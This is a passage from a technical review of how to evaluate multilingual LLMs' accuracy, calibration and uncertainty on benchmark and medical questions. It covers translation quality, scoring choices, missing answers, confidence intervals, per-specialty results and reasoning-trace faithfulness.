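Sapenov and Savelka conclude that machine translation may often be good enough where no official version exists. That seems fair for school questions in the languages they tested, but they tested none from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Machine translations may also follow the original wording closely, which could make them easier for a model trained mostly on English than the sentences a local user would write.

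Human translation doesn't guarantee quality either. Yeom and colleagues found major defects in about a quarter of the MMMLU items they audited. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) reports that a revision of MGSM, a human-translated set of school maths problems, changed 15.8% of the questions on average to fix errors and ambiguities. A speaker of each language should check that every translated question still has exactly one right answer, whoever translated it.

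The PISA test is also too small and too easy to evaluate confidence. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% in seven languages and 88% in Greek, a difference equivalent to three of the 25 questions. If the five answers to each question always agreed, the Greek score would mean 22 of 25 questions right, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 96%. Sapenov and Savelka didn't measure confidence, and even if they had, AUROC would be undefined in the seven languages without mistakes. The test questions have to be hard enough to produce errors in every language.

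### Scoring choices that create or hide a gap

Before scoring an answer, a program has to find the chosen option in the model's text. If it searches only for "Answer: B", it will overlook "Jibu: B" and count a correct Swahili answer as missing. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that 5% to 6% of responses to English medical questions broke the requested format. They used Llama 3.1 8B to match these responses to options, and it was correct in 92% of a sample of 100. Llama might do worse in Swahili, so extraction needs a separate check in each language.

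Another solution is to let the model write only one of the permitted letters. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* to prevent invalid answers when they measured option probabilities. The restriction gives every question an answer but hides how often the model would have failed to give one in normal use.

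Length limits can affect languages unequally. In the PISA test, Claude wrote about twice as many tokens in Thai as in English, so a limit that is generous in English could cut off many Thai traces before they reach an answer. The unfinished traces would probably skew toward harder questions, which tend to need longer reasoning.

Results can also be mislabeled if nobody checks the language of the traces. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, told Qwen3-14B to think in Swahili on Swahili MMMLU questions. Only 2% of the text in its traces was in Swahili, and its accuracy was 48%. When they began each trace with a Swahili phrase, 96% of the text was in Swahili and accuracy fell to 24%. Forcing the start of the trace lowered accuracy by only 6 points in English. An evaluation that relied on the instruction alone would have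 reported 48% as the accuracy of Swahili reasoning.

Testing only for English text would miss some language switches. Sapenov and Savelka saw Claude reason about the same Kazakh question in Kazakh in one run and mostly in Russian in another. They noticed because one of them speaks both languages.

The order of the options can also affect the results. Testoni and Calixto shuffled the options four times per question. A multilingual test should use the same shuffles in every language, so that a model's bias toward option A isn't mistaken for a difference between languages.

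### How dropping missing answers can mislead

Suppose a model answers 100 English questions, each with a confidence of 0.80, and gets 80 right. On the same questions in Swahili, 40 traces reach the length limit without an answer. The other 60 produce answers, each with a confidence of 0.80, and 48 of those are right.

If the evaluator drops the missing answers, Swahili looks as reliable as English. Now suppose the finished product stops long traces and makes the model pick a letter. On those 40 questions, it does no better than chance and gets 10 right, but still reports 0.80:

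| | English | Swahili, missing answers dropped | Swahili, letter forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers | 80 | 48 | 58 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

If the product instead sends unfinished questions to a person, they count as abstentions. Selective risk is then 20% in both languages, but coverage is 100% in English and 60% in Swahili. If the product shows the user an error message, only 48 of 100 Swahili speakers get a right answer. Evaluators should treat missing answers the way the product will, and always report how many there were.

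### What to report

An evaluation should report results separately for each language, including the number of questions asked, the share of valid answers, accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC. If the system can abstain, the results should also include coverage and selective risk at the threshold the system will use. A low ECE means little without the accuracy. The Brier score is easier to judge next to $a(1-a)$, the score for always reporting the average accuracy $a$ as the confidence.

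Every value also needs a confidence interval. Parallel questions give the best evidence for comparing languages because their difficulty is about the same. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly in English and 74% of them in Swahili, with 50 right only in English and 20 right only in Swahili. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 11.2 percentage points for the accuracy gap. Accounting for the pairing narrows it to between 2.8 and 9.2 points.

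*Bootstrapping* can give an interval for the AUROC and ECE. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the questions, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the measure. All language versions of a question should stay together in the sampling. On Belebele, questions about the same passage should also stay together, since its 900 questions share 488 passages.

An evaluation should report the result for the worst language separately, because an average over languages can hide a failure in one of them. But one language can score lowest by chance even if the model is equally accurate in all of them. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in each of 22 languages and the test had 200 questions per language, the lowest score would typically be about 75%. The evaluator should retest the lowest-scoring language on new questions before concluding that the model is less accurate in it than in the others.

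### Differences within one field

An average over subjects can be just as misleading. Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 English questions from eleven medical specialties. DeepSeek-R1-70B was 83% to 93% accurate in ten specialties but only 31% accurate in speech-language pathology, where all ten models scored between 27% and 35%. When good models all fail in one subject, the questions or the answer key may be at fault, and a specialist should check them.

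They also tested GPT-4.1, using the spread of ten sampled answers as the measure of uncertainty:

| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 93.9% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89.5% | 0.90 |
| Pediatrics | 89.9% | 0.84 |
| Gastroenterology | 90.1% | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 93.2% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31.2% | 0.50 |

GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate in clinical psychology and laboratory science, but its uncertainty estimates predicted mistakes much better in psychology. The psychology result is based on only six or seven wrong answers, though, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Testoni and Calixto also report calibration values, but some can't be right. For speech-language pathology, the average of ECE and Brier score is 0.016, which is impossibly low when accuracy is 31% and the uncertainty scores separate right answers from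 wrong ones no better than chance.

Performance also varied by question type. DeepSeek-R1-70B correctly answered 84% of questions about diagnosis and 63% about procedures and operations. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained on medical text, was the most accurate on procedures, but its uncertainty estimates were the worst of the seven models compared there.

Guarantees can fail in the same way. Testoni and Calixto also used conformal prediction, aiming for sets of options that include the right answer 90% of the time. For OpenBioLLM-70B, the sets included it 90.1% of the time overall but only 86.2% of the time in infectious diseases. The infectious disease result comes from about 145 questions, so the shortfall could be due to chance. Checking eleven specialties in 22 languages would mean testing 242 groups, each with hundreds of questions. A clinic can't test them all, so it should start with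 the languages and specialties in which a mistake would do the most harm.

### Whether the trace supports the answer

A doctor might read the reasoning trace to decide whether to trust an answer. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, tested whether traces support the answers that follow them. They collected about 65,000 traces from six open models on Global-MMLU questions in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. Their method had three steps:

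1. Translate the trace into English and remove the final answer.
2. Have another model, Llama 4 Scout, decide which option the remaining text supports, if any.
3. Count a mismatch if this differs from the answer the first model gave.

These are results for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. The last row follows from the other three:

| | English | Hindi | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
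| Mismatches among right answers | 0.6% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Mismatches among wrong answers | 3.4% | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| Share of mismatches with a wrong answer | 45% | 68% | 40% |

A mismatch between a model's reasoning trace and its answer is a reason to distrust the answer, but most wrong answers don't have one. Even in Korean, 82% of this model's wrong answers had a trace that supported them. A trace that supports an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

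Ovalle and colleagues emphasize that mismatches were at least twice as common in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones, but Korean accounts for much of the gap. In the other three languages with non-Latin scripts, the rate was 1.6 to 2.2 times the Latin-script rate, depending on the model. The Korean results may partly reflect bad translation into English, since a native speaker checked only Spanish traces.

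The judge wasn't very reliable either, choosing the same option as the human reviewers in only 15 of 24 cases (62.5%). In one example from the paper, the translated trace rejects option A and supports D, yet the judge recorded A. With so many judging errors, differences of a few percentage points between languages are hard to trust. The study also kept only responses with a valid option letter, so its results don't show how often traces led to no answer.

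### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A model may not have used its reasoning trace to reach its answer, even when the trace supports that answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this on MGSM by changing a number in the last sentence of the trace and asking for the answer again. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the changed number as its answer in 12% of cases in English and 60% in Swahili. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 2% and 4%.

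R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's accuracy on Chinese problems fell from 87% to 40% when it had to use reasoning traces it had written in Telugu. Answers can therefore depend heavily on the trace, but the extent varies with the model and the language.

Zhao and colleagues take a stronger reaction to such changes as a sign that the trace is more faithful. But a model that copies a planted mistake isn't reasoning well, and one that ignores it may have worked out the answer again or remembered it from training. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 had seen the problems before. The problems were also in maths and had numerical answers, so the results may not apply to multiple choice.

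A developer could run a similar test on a multiple-choice system by changing the last step of the reasoning trace to favor a wrong option. If the model then chooses that option and still reports 95% confidence, its confidence score mostly measures agreement with the trace.

Simple features of the reasoning trace can help predict mistakes, whether or not the trace explains the answer. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, the questions the model asked itself and the occurrences of "Wait", then trained a linear model on these counts. For DeepSeek-R1-70B in the six common specialties, the linear model's score had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.661 for the average token probability and 0.837 for the spread of ten sampled answers.

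An uncertainty score based on features of the reasoning trace needs retraining for every model and language. More uses of "Wait" predicted wrong answers for DeepSeek-R1-70B but right answers for s1.1-32B, the other model tested. Ki and colleagues examined 16 features of maths traces in ten languages and found that some were associated with higher accuracy in one language and lower accuracy in another.

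### From multiple choice to open questions

Patients don't supply four answer options with their questions. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether success on multiple choice carries over to other formats, using seven models that are all now old. They kept only the questions that each model answered correctly in every order of the options, then asked about each option separately.

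The models usually accepted the right option but often accepted wrong ones too. On MMLU questions, GPT-4o rejected 73% of the wrong options and LLaMA 3 70B rejected only 42%. When "None of the above" replaced the right option, GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time and LLaMA 3 70B chose it 23% of the time.

On a multiple-choice question, a model may choose B because it seems more plausible than A, C and D, even if the model can't verify that B is right. A confidence score that compares the options has the same weakness. On an open question, the model has to generate the candidate answers itself, and the right one may not be among them. The models in Testoni and Calixto's study wrote free-form answers, but they were given the options first.

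Newer models may handle this better, but a developer should test it. One simple test is to remove the right option from some questions and see whether confidence falls. If users will ask open questions, the evaluation must include questions without options. Speakers of each language should then grade at least a sample of the answers, because judge models' errors vary by language.

### Closed models

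Companies often hide the reasoning traces and token probabilities of their models, which limits what an outsider can test:

| What the service returns | What one can measure |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Accuracy, stated confidence, and agreement among repeated or translated questions |
| The number of tokens used | Length of the hidden reasoning, a rough sign of difficulty |
| Option probabilities | Answer-token probability |
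| The full trace | Its language, whether it supports the answer, and features such as expressions of doubt |

The first row is enough to measure calibration, discrimination, coverage and selective risk. But without the trace, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model reasoned in Swahili or English when answering a Swahili question, or why its confidence is less reliable in one language than in another.

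Yao and colleagues published confidence results in 51 languages for three closed models from 2026, gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider, but these models return option probabilities without a reasoning trace. The evidence above is thinner for closed models that reason. In the PISA test, Sapenov and Savelka measured the accuracy, token use and cost of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, but not their confidence. The developers of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash published no calibration results at release.

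A clinic that wants to use a newer reasoning model should ask the developer for results in each language and expect to run its own test. It should request a fixed version of the model, as Sapenov and Savelka did, and repeat the test before switching to another version.
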